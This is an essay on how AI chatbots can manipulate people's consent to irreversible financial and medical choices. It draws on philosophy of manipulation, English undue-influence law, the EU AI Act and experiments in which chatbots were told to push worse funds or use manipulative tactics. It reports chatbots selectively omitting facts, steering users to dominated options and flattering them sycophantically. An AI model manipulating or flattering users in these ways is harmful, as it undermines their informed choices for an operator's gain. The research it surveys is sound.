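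A scale of pressure doesn't cover manipulation that uses no pressure. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon says that 90 per cent survive it than when he says that 10 per cent die. Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to give one figure first. The encyclopedia contains a counterexample, in which a passenger on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. A chatbot also has to put some fact first, but an operator that tries a thousand orderings and keeps the one that sells the most annuities is doing much more than it has to.

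### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. The target doesn't notice the influence and could not easily discover it by trying.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Klenk also explains the view's appeal, which is that secrecy would distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. If a man sees how someone is influencing him and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what went wrong, and if he goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion.

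Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to give her faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also be faulty, if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Philosophers with similar views disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to think it is.

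Klenk instead argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person the reasons that bear on their choice. This definition includes guilt trips as well as hidden tricks.

Suppose the pension chatbot tells the man that the annuity will pay him for life, that the income won't fall with the stock market, and that he will never have to manage investments. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that another insurer might pay more to someone with a heart condition, and that money left invested could pass to his children.

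On the hidden-influence account, whether the chatbot manipulates him depends on what he knows about it. If he thinks it is a neutral guide, he can't see that it selected the facts to make a sale. If he has read a notice that the chatbot exists to sell the provider's annuities, the influence is not hidden and doesn't count as manipulation, even if he reads the same three facts and buys for the same reasons.

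Noggle's account fits the omission better. Each of the man's beliefs is true, but he is thinking about market crashes when he should also be thinking about his heart and the rate he could get elsewhere. A notice about the chatbot's purpose would not correct that. The provider can't defend itself by pointing out that a language model may have no opinion about which facts matter, because the provider knows how its own rates compare.

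Klenk's account focuses on how the chatbot came to use those facts. Software doesn't care about anything, so the carelessness must lie in how people built and directed it. If the provider rewarded the chatbot only for completed sales, training reinforced whatever tactics led to sales, regardless of whether they helped the man see his real reasons. Regulators can apply this account in practice because they can inspect a training objective more easily than they can prove what an executive intended.

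The three accounts come apart when the chatbot's behaviour changes:

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Faulty states of mind | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as neutral and gives one-sided facts | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Admits it is selling and gives one-sided facts | Probably not | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Openly repeats the offer every day until he gives in | Not manipulation | Only if worn-down resistance is a fault | Manipulation |
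| Admits it is selling and gives both sides, because tests show that this sells most | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

The last row shows that Klenk's account is a poor test of consent on its own. If the man receives a balanced explanation, understands it and buys, his consent is valid even if the provider gave a balanced explanation only to increase its profits. Carelessness is a good reason to criticise an operator and inspect its product, but whether it invalidates a person's consent depends on what he understood and whether he could have refused. Noggle's account comes closest to a test of understanding, and the scale of pressure can be used to judge whether he could have refused.

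### Whether good arguments can be too effective

The case is harder if the chatbot gives the woman true and relevant reasons for sterilisation, answers each of her objections well, and uses no tricks or pressure. Suppose nine out of ten women like her end up agreeing. Faden and Beauchamp would call this rational persuasion and therefore no threat to consent, however high the success rate.

There are good reasons to think that a convincing argument does not by itself make consent invalid. A doctor who explains that a burst appendix can kill will persuade nearly every patient to have surgery, and nobody thinks she has overpowered them. Her patients still make the decision themselves, because they would have refused if her reasons had been bad. A rule that cancelled consent whenever the arguments were too convincing would invalidate consent given after the clearest explanations, and it would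 treat adults as unfit to hear a strong case. Critics have also overestimated persuasion before. The encyclopedia cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence in the 1990s that some advertising manipulates people but has much less power over them than its critics suppose.

The defence is weakest where it assumes that bad reasons would have failed. One way to test this assumption is to give the same chatbot the opposite instruction. Suppose that 60 per cent of women choose sterilisation when the clinic tells the chatbot to recommend it, that 15 per cent of similar women choose it when the clinic tells the chatbot to recommend the implant, and that everything said in both sets of conversations is true. Then at least 45 per cent of these women (60 − 15) would have chosen differently if the clinic had given the other instruction. Each of them could give good reasons for her choice,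 but the clinic's instruction determined which reasons she heard. These figures are invented, and experiments would be needed to measure how much real systems change people's choices.

Three features of a chatbot make this result more likely. It can pick the few true facts, out of thousands, that will matter most to this woman, because she has just told it what she cares about. It can also argue better than she can. A vague feeling that she might want something else at 40 may be her best reason to wait, but she would probably lose a debate about it. And it never has to stop, whereas a human salesperson gets tired and has other customers.

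A chatbot can patiently answer each new doubt without harm, but it is applying pressure when it repeats itself until the person is too tired to keep objecting. The philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue with a dull task. Almost half obeyed, even though the researchers had told them they could leave at any time. Some obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. The experiment is weak evidence about surgery, because the task was trivial and the robot was physically present, but it does show that people can give in to pressure even when they know they may refuse.

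The man has less protection than a jury, which hears both barristers and has a judge to decide what each may leave out. He hears one side, in private, from a company that gains if he agrees. This difference weakens the defenders' reply that advocates have always been able to argue either side, and that nobody says a good barrister controls the jury because she could win for either the prosecution or the defence. The man could ask another chatbot for the case against the annuity and have it within a minute. That is a real protection that earlier customers lacked, but it works only if he thinks of asking before he taps the button.

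On balance, consent is invalid when a person relies on reasons selected by someone with a stake in the outcome and has no real chance to test that selection. Good reasons do not become a form of control just because they are convincing, so making the chatbot less articulate would not fix the problem. The man needs the missing facts, some time, and another source of advice before he agrees, because the purchase is irreversible.

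### How courts identify undue influence

English courts have long set aside transactions that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had used undue influence to get her to sign.

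In undue influence cases, judges look at how the person came to want the transaction. Threats and bullying count, but they are not necessary. Someone may agree because she trusts the person proposing the transaction, and he may exploit that trust without any visible act of persuasion. The House of Lords said that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under undue influence, so even a perfect score on a comprehension test can't rule it out.

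A claimant who has no direct evidence of abuse can still prove her case in stages. She first has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. For certain relationships, including solicitor and client, parent and child, and doctor and patient, the court presumes influence and allows no evidence against it. It does not presume influence between husband and wife or between banker and customer, so the claimant has to prove that the trust existed.

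She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Without this requirement, a father would have to justify every birthday present from his children. The judges took their test from *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 case about a woman who gave away almost all her property. A gift calls for explanation if it is too large to attribute to friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts usually doesn't meet this test, because she often lives on what the business earns.

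If the claimant proves both points, the court may infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it. Lawyers call this the presumption of undue influence. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had persuaded his children to mortgage their inheritance to pay his debts. The children won, although nobody could prove what pressure he had used, because they trusted him and knew little of business, and he did not come to court to explain himself.

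The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the claimant took independent advice. The adviser must have no interest in the matter and must clearly explain the nature and consequences of the act to her. The adviser does not have to approve of the act, since adults may make unwise choices. The court must still decide whether the advice freed her from the other person's influence.

### What a bank must do

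The judges also had to decide when a husband's misconduct should count against the bank. They held that a lender is "put on inquiry" whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and the relationship between them is not commercial. The bank must then write to the wife directly, give her solicitor the financial details, and wait for written confirmation that he has advised her. The solicitor must meet her face to face without her husband present. He must tell her that she could lose her home, how much she might owe, and that the decision is hers alone, and then check that she wants to go ahead.

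The UK Supreme Court extended this rule in *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025). Ms Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met her partner, though she owned her home outright and had substantial savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a property he was building, and two years later they remortgaged it for £384,000. The loan's stated purposes included paying off £39,500 of his own debts, about a tenth of the total. The justices held that lenders must follow the full procedure whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan goes to one partner's debts. They wanted a rule that lenders could apply without judging how much one partner dominated the other.

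It is easy to follow a simple rule without protecting anyone. The wives' lawyers in 2001 called independent legal advice a charade, and *Box ticking justice* (2025) makes much the same complaint about how lenders and lawyers apply the procedure today. Stevens (2025) goes further in *UKSC on undue influence*, an email to other lawyers on the day of the Waller-Edwards judgment. Stevens argues that if someone persists with a plainly bad transaction after a lawyer has explained why it is bad, that persistence is probably the best sign of undue influence the lender will ever get. The argument is persuasive for people controlled by a partner, but many others persist because they want to take a risk, and a rule based on persistence alone would stop them too.

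### A long relationship with a chatbot

One conversation with a pension provider's chatbot would probably not create enough trust for the presumption. It is more plausible if the annuity is recommended by an assistant that the man has used every day for two years. The assistant has helped him through his heart trouble and manages his budget, and he has stopped asking his daughter about money because the assistant is quicker.

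Trust is the easiest element to prove. The judges in *Etridge* said that the relationships in which one person can influence another are endlessly varied, and that the question is how much trust exists, not which category the relationship belongs to. Chatbot designers also know how to produce trust. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that remember personal details, mirror emotions and present their actions as care, until people interpret the exchange as they would a human relationship. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own.

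The man would find it harder to show that the purchase calls for an explanation. People buy annuities for ordinary reasons, and £150,000 is a normal sum to spend on one. He would have a better case if the assistant had steered him to an insurer whose rate was well below what others offer people with his condition. Figueroa (2026) mentions a husband whose in-app spending on a virtual girlfriend had reached $10,000 by the time his wife found out. A single gift of that size to a new acquaintance would call for an explanation, but hundreds of small payments might each look harmless, so a court would have to be willing to consider them together.

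If he reached that point, the presumption would help him a great deal, because he wouldn't need to prove how the model had influenced him, which even its developers might struggle to explain. The company, which has the transcripts, would have to answer with evidence. It could not rely on a second chatbot of its own to show that he had received independent advice. A rival's chatbot with no commission at stake might explain the consequences clearly enough, but a court used to face-to-face meetings with solicitors may want a human adviser.

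The remaining question is who exercised the influence. *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) observes that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between human beings, while AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that people define. A chatbot can't be a defendant and has no interests of its own to prefer. The natural answer is to treat the man's trust in the assistant as trust in the company that runs it, because that company chose the objective and receives the money. This applies even though he feels attached to the assistant and has never thought about the company. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) likewise argues that the company deploying such a system owes the user duties that its standard terms should not be able to disclaim.

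When the company that runs the assistant also sells the annuity, a court can set the sale aside and order the money returned. If a different insurer sells it, that insurer is a third party, like the bank in *Etridge*. The rule about being put on inquiry won't usually help the man, because it covers people who guarantee someone else's debts, and he is buying something for himself. He would probably have to show that the insurer knew of the abuse or that the assistant acted on its behalf. A commission paid for the recommendation would be useful evidence, but if the insurer paid no commission and didn't know of the abuse, the sale would probably stand.

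The woman's position is different because English courts presume influence between doctor and patient, and the clinic should not escape that presumption by having software give the advice. English judges have also recognised undue influence in treatment decisions. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal upheld doctors' decision to give a blood transfusion to a patient who had refused one after her mother spoke to her alone. But setting aside the clinic's contract would get the woman her fee back and leave her sterilised, so the doctrine protects her only if someone raises it before the operation.

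### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The law of undue influence depends on the injured person going to court afterwards, whereas Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain systems outright. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation has four parts, and a case must satisfy all of them:

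1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is involved, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. According to the Act's preamble, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the company need not have intended it. The preamble also protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising.

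The man's case might meet the harm threshold if the chatbot cost him a large part of his retirement income. It is much less certain whether three true facts amount to a manipulative technique. The Act doesn't define manipulation, so a regulator would have to choose between theories like those above. If the regulator adopted the hidden-influence account, the provider could defend itself by pointing to a notice that the chatbot sells annuities.

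The threshold also leaves out small losses. A chatbot that led 100,000 people to overpay by €50 each would cost them €5 million in total, but none of them would clearly have suffered significant harm. Regulators could try to rely on the Act's reference to harm to a group of persons. The Digital Fairness Act, a separate EU initiative, targets such consumer practices more directly.

Sterilisation exposes a deeper problem with a test based on harm. Suppose the clinic's chatbot manipulates childless women into the operation and 6.3 per cent of them regret it, the lowest estimate for such women. The clinic could argue that serious harm is not "reasonably likely", since about 94 per cent have no regrets. The better reply is that permanently losing one's fertility without valid consent is itself a significant harm, whatever one later feels. The Act's wording allows that reading but doesn't require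 it. The House of Lords avoided this problem in the law of undue influence, where a claimant need not show that the transaction was bad for her, although such cases rarely reach court unless it was.

The Act's list of vulnerabilities also has gaps. Xu and colleagues point out that illness, divorce or unemployment can make a person vulnerable within a couple of months, and that the people most at risk in a conversation often fit no listed group. Ms Waller-Edwards, who had savings and a mortgage-free house, would have been hard to place on the list. A chatbot can also create the vulnerability it later exploits. Berzuk and colleagues cite DiPaola and Calo, who argue that vulnerability changes with circumstances and that designers can produce it deliberately. If a lonely man comes to depend on a companion app, the app has made him vulnerable, but his dependence probably doesn't count as a "specific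 social or economic situation".

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, recommends that the Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The preamble already mentions psychological health, so the change would mainly remove doubt. It would still be hard to prove that a particular companion caused the damage, especially if the user was lonely before downloading it.

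Even a clear breach of Article 5 would not settle whether the man still owns the annuity. The article bans the system and exposes the company to a fine, but national contract law determines what happens to contracts that customers have already signed. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) examines the same question for Britain, where the Act does not apply. A British customer would have to rely on existing doctrines such as misrepresentation and undue influence. Misrepresentation generally requires a false statement, and the chatbot made none.

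## How strongly AI advice moves financial and health choices

These gaps in the law matter more the more strongly chatbots can influence people's decisions. Researchers have measured this influence on choices about index funds, food supplements, clothes and gifts to charity, nearly always involving small sums. The effects are large on financial choices, weaker on health choices, and mixed when the chatbot hasn't been told to persuade.

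### A fund that pays less in every market

It is hard to prove that advice led an investor to choose badly, because a bad choice may turn out well and people differ in how much risk they want. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering people two index funds, one of which was certain to pay less.

Both funds tracked the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. Provider A had the lower order fee (β), a fixed sum that comes off each payment into the fund, and the higher management fee (α), a percentage of the final value. Provider B had the opposite combination. Out of each payment x, a provider leaves the saver (x − β)(1 − α) before returns. The market then multiplies that amount by the same factor whichever provider she uses, so the provider that leaves her more before returns also pays her more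 at the end, in a boom or a crash. It follows that A is better when

x < [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] / (αA − αB)

Suppose A charges 1 per order and 2 per cent, while B charges 3 per order and 1 per cent. The threshold is (3 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) / 0.01 = 199. A saver who pays in 100 keeps 99 × 0.98 = 97.02 with A and 97 × 0.99 = 96.03 with B, before returns. A saver who pays in 300 keeps 293.02 with A and 294.03 with B, so B is better. Economists call the worse option "dominated", and no attitude to risk could justify choosing it.

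The experiment used steeper fees. Provider A charged 2 units plus 9 per cent and provider B charged 6 units plus 3 per cent, which put the threshold at 66.7 units. Each investor received 100 units in each of six periods and decided how much to invest before seeing the exact fees or hearing from any adviser. That amount determined which provider was better for her.

### The same chatbot with opposite instructions

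Some investors then chose a provider alone. Others first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to promote one randomly picked provider. In one version, the chatbot appeared as a neutral AI adviser. In another, it belonged to the investor's bank, played by a second participant who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. A further group took advice from another participant who could earn the same bonus. Investors in these last two groups knew that the bank or human adviser might gain from their choice, but not which provider carried the bonus.

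| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The model could tell the funds apart. When the researchers asked it directly which provider was better, in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99 per cent of the time.

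This is close to the test of opposite instructions in the previous section. By the same reasoning, at least 52.8 per cent of investors would have chosen differently if the neutral chatbot had received the other instruction. But that test assumed that everything the chatbot said was true. Here, the chatbot presumably left out the comparison of the two payouts or got it wrong when it recommended the worse fund, because an accurate comparison would have undermined the recommendation.

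Chatbot advice also misled investors who would have chosen well by themselves. Among those who had invested 67 units or more, for whom provider B was better, 87.7 per cent chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4 per cent did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other provider. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people look for the lowest management fee, which happened to give this group the right answer. People who rely on that rule cannot counter a chatbot's argument about order fees.

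The same habit misled people who had invested less, and only 28.1 per cent of them chose the better fund without a chatbot. A chatbot promoting that fund raised the figure to 74.4 per cent, or 85.6 per cent when it was presented as the bank's own. A rule that kept persuasive chatbots away from savers would have cost these people money.

Investors could barely tell good advice from bad. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. A pension provider that relied on customer ratings would see only a small drop after bad advice and might well ignore it.

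### Chatbots against human advisers

The bank's chatbot clearly swayed more investors than the lay advisers did. It moved another 9.9 per cent of investors to the better fund when it promoted that fund, and another 13.6 per cent away from the better fund when it promoted the worse one. The lay advisers may have struggled to work out the fees themselves, so the researchers added a smaller group of 200 investors who talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers.

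The chatbot's advantage over these professionals was much smaller. When Greubel and colleagues combined the results for both versions of the chatbot, it was 6.4 points better than the professionals at promoting the better fund, though this difference was only marginally significant. It was 3.6 points better at promoting the worse fund, which could easily be chance. The man with the pension would therefore probably face about as much pressure from a skilled salesperson on commission, at least in a conversation this short. The chatbot has a clearer advantage in scale, since it can talk to every customer at once.

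Investors could send up to ten messages but most often sent one. The number of messages hardly differed between human and AI advisers, and both mostly made arguments about fees. GPT-5 mini, which was not told who had given the advice, rated the AI's persuasiveness at 6.22 out of 9 and the humans' at 4.73. These scores accounted for most of the AI's advantage in one analysis and rather less in another. GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice, so its scores may be biased toward its own style, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

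### Policy, finance and health compared

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers ran a much larger set of experiments, testing Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants considered a public policy. Others divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in Britain, $1,000 in the United States) between a steady fund and a risky one. A third group chose between two invented health supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

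Everyone first said which way they leaned. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. For half of these conversations, the researchers told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. For the other half, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Among people who had leaned the other way, these shares ended up on the promoted side:

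| | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The comparison is between chatting with the model and reading one-sided material, so it measures how much conversation adds to the effect of biased text. In finance it added a lot, even when the model was instructed not to deceive. People who already leaned towards the promoted fund also moved much further towards it after a chat. Neither fund was better for everyone, so these changes weren't necessarily mistakes. A change of sides could also be small, since moving from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale counted as one.

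Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people would act on their new opinions. Participants in the finance study could keep a small bonus (£1 in Britain, $1 in the United States) or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. After reading the cards, 52 per cent staked at least some of it. After talking to the chatbot, 60 per cent did when it had been given the milder instruction and 62 per cent when it had been given the manipulative one. Requests to discuss the plan with a professional adviser did not rise significantly.

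The health results were much weaker. The chatbot changed more minds than the cards did only when it was instructed to manipulate. Under the milder instruction, it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences (50 per cent against 58). About a tenth of participants gave up part of their bonus for a short trial of the supplement, and neither chatbot changed that share significantly.

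These results are weak evidence that people are harder to sway about their health. The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users and were far more persuasive than the cards in the other two domains. The chatbot also seems to have been dull when discussing health. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 under the milder instruction, compared with 4.1 in finance, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training may have made it stick closely to its script. A clinic that built a livelier chatbot might get quite different results.

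Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a test result from one country holds in another.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires a regulator to show that a system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Akbulut and colleagues had another model search the conversations for eight such techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. They searched only the conversations about public policy, because that was the topic on which they had checked the model's judgment. At least one of the eight techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of the chatbot's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal.

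When the chatbot gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, people did not change their opinions about policy significantly more often. Opinions changed less often when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The count of manipulative replies is also rough, because the model that did the counting was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set of difficult ones.

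Manipulation sometimes made the AI's advice more influential. In finance, the manipulative instruction strengthened more people's existing preferences than the milder one did (49 per cent against 42), and in health it changed more people's minds. But a regulator who checked a pension provider's chatbot only for manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips, could easily approve a polite chatbot that influenced just as many customers.

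### Shopping with a chatbot

Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more, and those who used the steering version spent over €1 more on average. The items had similar Amazon ratings in every group, so people who spent more didn't clearly get better clothes, although star ratings are a crude measure of quality.

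Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to raise anyone's spending. Zac and Gal trace the effect partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search favours items that sell well, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which tend to cost more. An adviser with no conflict of interest can therefore cost people money simply by favouring familiar names. A chatbot that recommended annuities from the most famous insurers would have the same fault.

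Chatbot users trusted their source less and found the task harder than people who used ordinary search, but they still spent more, so distrust evidently didn't protect them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found, using sponsored books, that the effect extends to the product itself when the operator does have something to sell.

### Chatbots that nobody has told to persuade

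Most people who ask an AI for advice use a general chatbot that isn't selling a product. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether such a chatbot changes what people do with money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

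Average gifts were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with samples of this size, the AI could still have lowered the average gift by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Participants found the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. How convincing people find a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change their choices.

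The AI may have had little effect because it adapted to each person. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The amount people had planned to give strongly predicted the amount they gave.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. These were their own accounts, and someone who had already planned to change jobs might say that she took the advice. People don't accept everything a chatbot tells them, though. The same article cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

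### Sycophantic advice

A chatbot that adapts to its user may tell her what she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In Maier and colleagues' study, 87 per cent of the AI advisers endorsed what the person planned to do, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI also made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a quarrel. Maier's team point out that Cheng's human comparison came mostly from Reddit, an online forum where people tend to argue, so the gap between AI models and ordinary friends may be smaller than that figure suggests.

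The woman at the clinic arrives saying that she wants no children, and a sycophantic chatbot would seem likely to strengthen that preference. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this idea on about 1,500 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a list of 30 that included investing, saving and sharing money. Before most of the decisions, they chatted with an AI for up to four minutes.

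The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided without a chat. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. Of 249 researchers asked for a prediction, 82 per cent thought AI advice would drive people further apart.

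Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the other 38 per cent, and that most users already expect a chatbot to flatter them and discount what it says. They also found that people were more confident after a chat that they had made the best decision for themselves. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose too, so some of that confidence was justified. A decision about sterilisation has no correct answer to check against, so greater confidence could come from either a better understanding of the choice or a pleasant conversation.

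In experiments reported in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people talked to a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. A chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced their belief in it by about 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with people who did an unrelated task. A chatbot instructed only to discuss the misconception did no better on average than the unrelated task, and 27.6 per cent of the people who used it became more convinced of the mistake, compared with 10.8 per cent after the unrelated task.

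The two studies are compatible if the benefit depends on the chatbot providing, unprompted, a fact the person lacks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, it often did. Ross, So and Lo found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave inconsistent answers about the misconceptions and sometimes endorsed them, so a friendly discussion could make a false belief seem more credible. If the man with the pension believes that all insurers will offer him roughly the same income, a conversation about annuities that doesn't correct him could leave him surer of it.

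### How good AI financial advice is

If people act on AI advice, its quality matters as much as its influence. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending, saving and investing. They sent these questions to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers all their lives.

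Most people would do better by the standards of economic theory if they followed the model's advice. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30, whereas many of the real respondents had little at any age. The model recommended broad share funds over individual shares and cryptocurrency, and a smaller proportion in shares after the age of 45. Many households can't afford a human adviser and would benefit from advice of this standard at almost no cost.

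The model's advice had weaknesses that matter particularly for retirement. It favoured round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and it told retired people to spend too little of their savings. It also recommended that men hold more in shares than women. About two-thirds of that difference came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical questions. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice, but Choukhmane and colleagues didn't test this.

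A chatbot can also collect a customer's details and then hardly use them. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and measured which facts shaped the portfolios they recommended. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried between 57 and 88 per cent of the weight, and income carried very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the facts more evenly, so the problem may lessen as models improve.

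This is a second way the man with the pension could lose the higher income his heart condition could bring. A chatbot might ask about his health, acknowledge his answer, and still recommend the same annuity it would offer any cautious customer. Because it asked, he would have even less reason to doubt its recommendation than if it hadn't. He sees only his own recommendation, so he can't compare it with one for a customer who differs only in health, which would expose the fault.

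### From pence to pensions

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Picking the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, and about 6 pence if she had invested everything, based on the fees and average returns that Greubel, Guhling and Herweg used. Few people would spend long checking a recommendation to save 6 pence. With £150,000 at stake, the man has reason to read the contract, take a day to think and ring his daughter, and each of these would weaken the chatbot's influence on him.

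Other differences could make AI advice more influential outside the experiments. The investors had never used their chatbot before and mostly sent it a single message, whereas the man might have trusted his for years, and it could bring up the annuity every week. The experimental chatbots also had very little information about the people they were advising, while the clinic's would have information about the woman's fears. These studies can't show which set of differences has the larger effect.

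The findings apply better to the pension than to the operation. Choosing between annuities resembles choosing between funds, because most people find the charges and rates hard to compare, and one offer can simply be worse than another. The man probably has no strong feelings about either insurer. The woman may have held her view about children for years, and the donation study suggests that people tend to stay close to what they already intended. The closest evidence on health is about a supplement that people could try for a few days, and the chatbot didn't change what they did.

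Researchers can't close this gap by running the same experiment with real operations. Akbulut and colleagues measured small losses because, they note, causing participants real harm would be indefensible. A trial could ethically vary the advice only where either version would be acceptable, for example by changing which of two suitable contraceptives a chatbot describes first. Such a trial would measure the effect of gentle steering but not of hard selling, which is the effect researchers most need to measure.

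Even a small effect can matter when a decision is irreversible. If higher stakes made people so careful that the 29.3-point effect shrank to a tenth of its size, a provider that tried to steer 10,000 customers towards a worse annuity would still sell it to about 290 people who would otherwise have chosen better. Once any cancellation period had passed, none of them could get their money back.

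## Whether labels and warnings protect people from AI persuasion

A notice is the cheapest protection against a persuasive chatbot. It leaves the choice with the customer and lets the company go on selling. Notices differ in what they disclose. An identity label reads "this is an AI", a sponsorship label reads "this product is sponsored", and an intent disclosure reads "this system is trying to persuade you, by these means". Experiments from 2026 suggest that how well a notice protects people depends heavily on which message it carries.

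### How a notice could work

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. It holds that people learn over their lifetimes how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and how to respond. Once people recognise a persuasion attempt, they interpret it differently. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment about a coat until they remember that the assistant earns commission.

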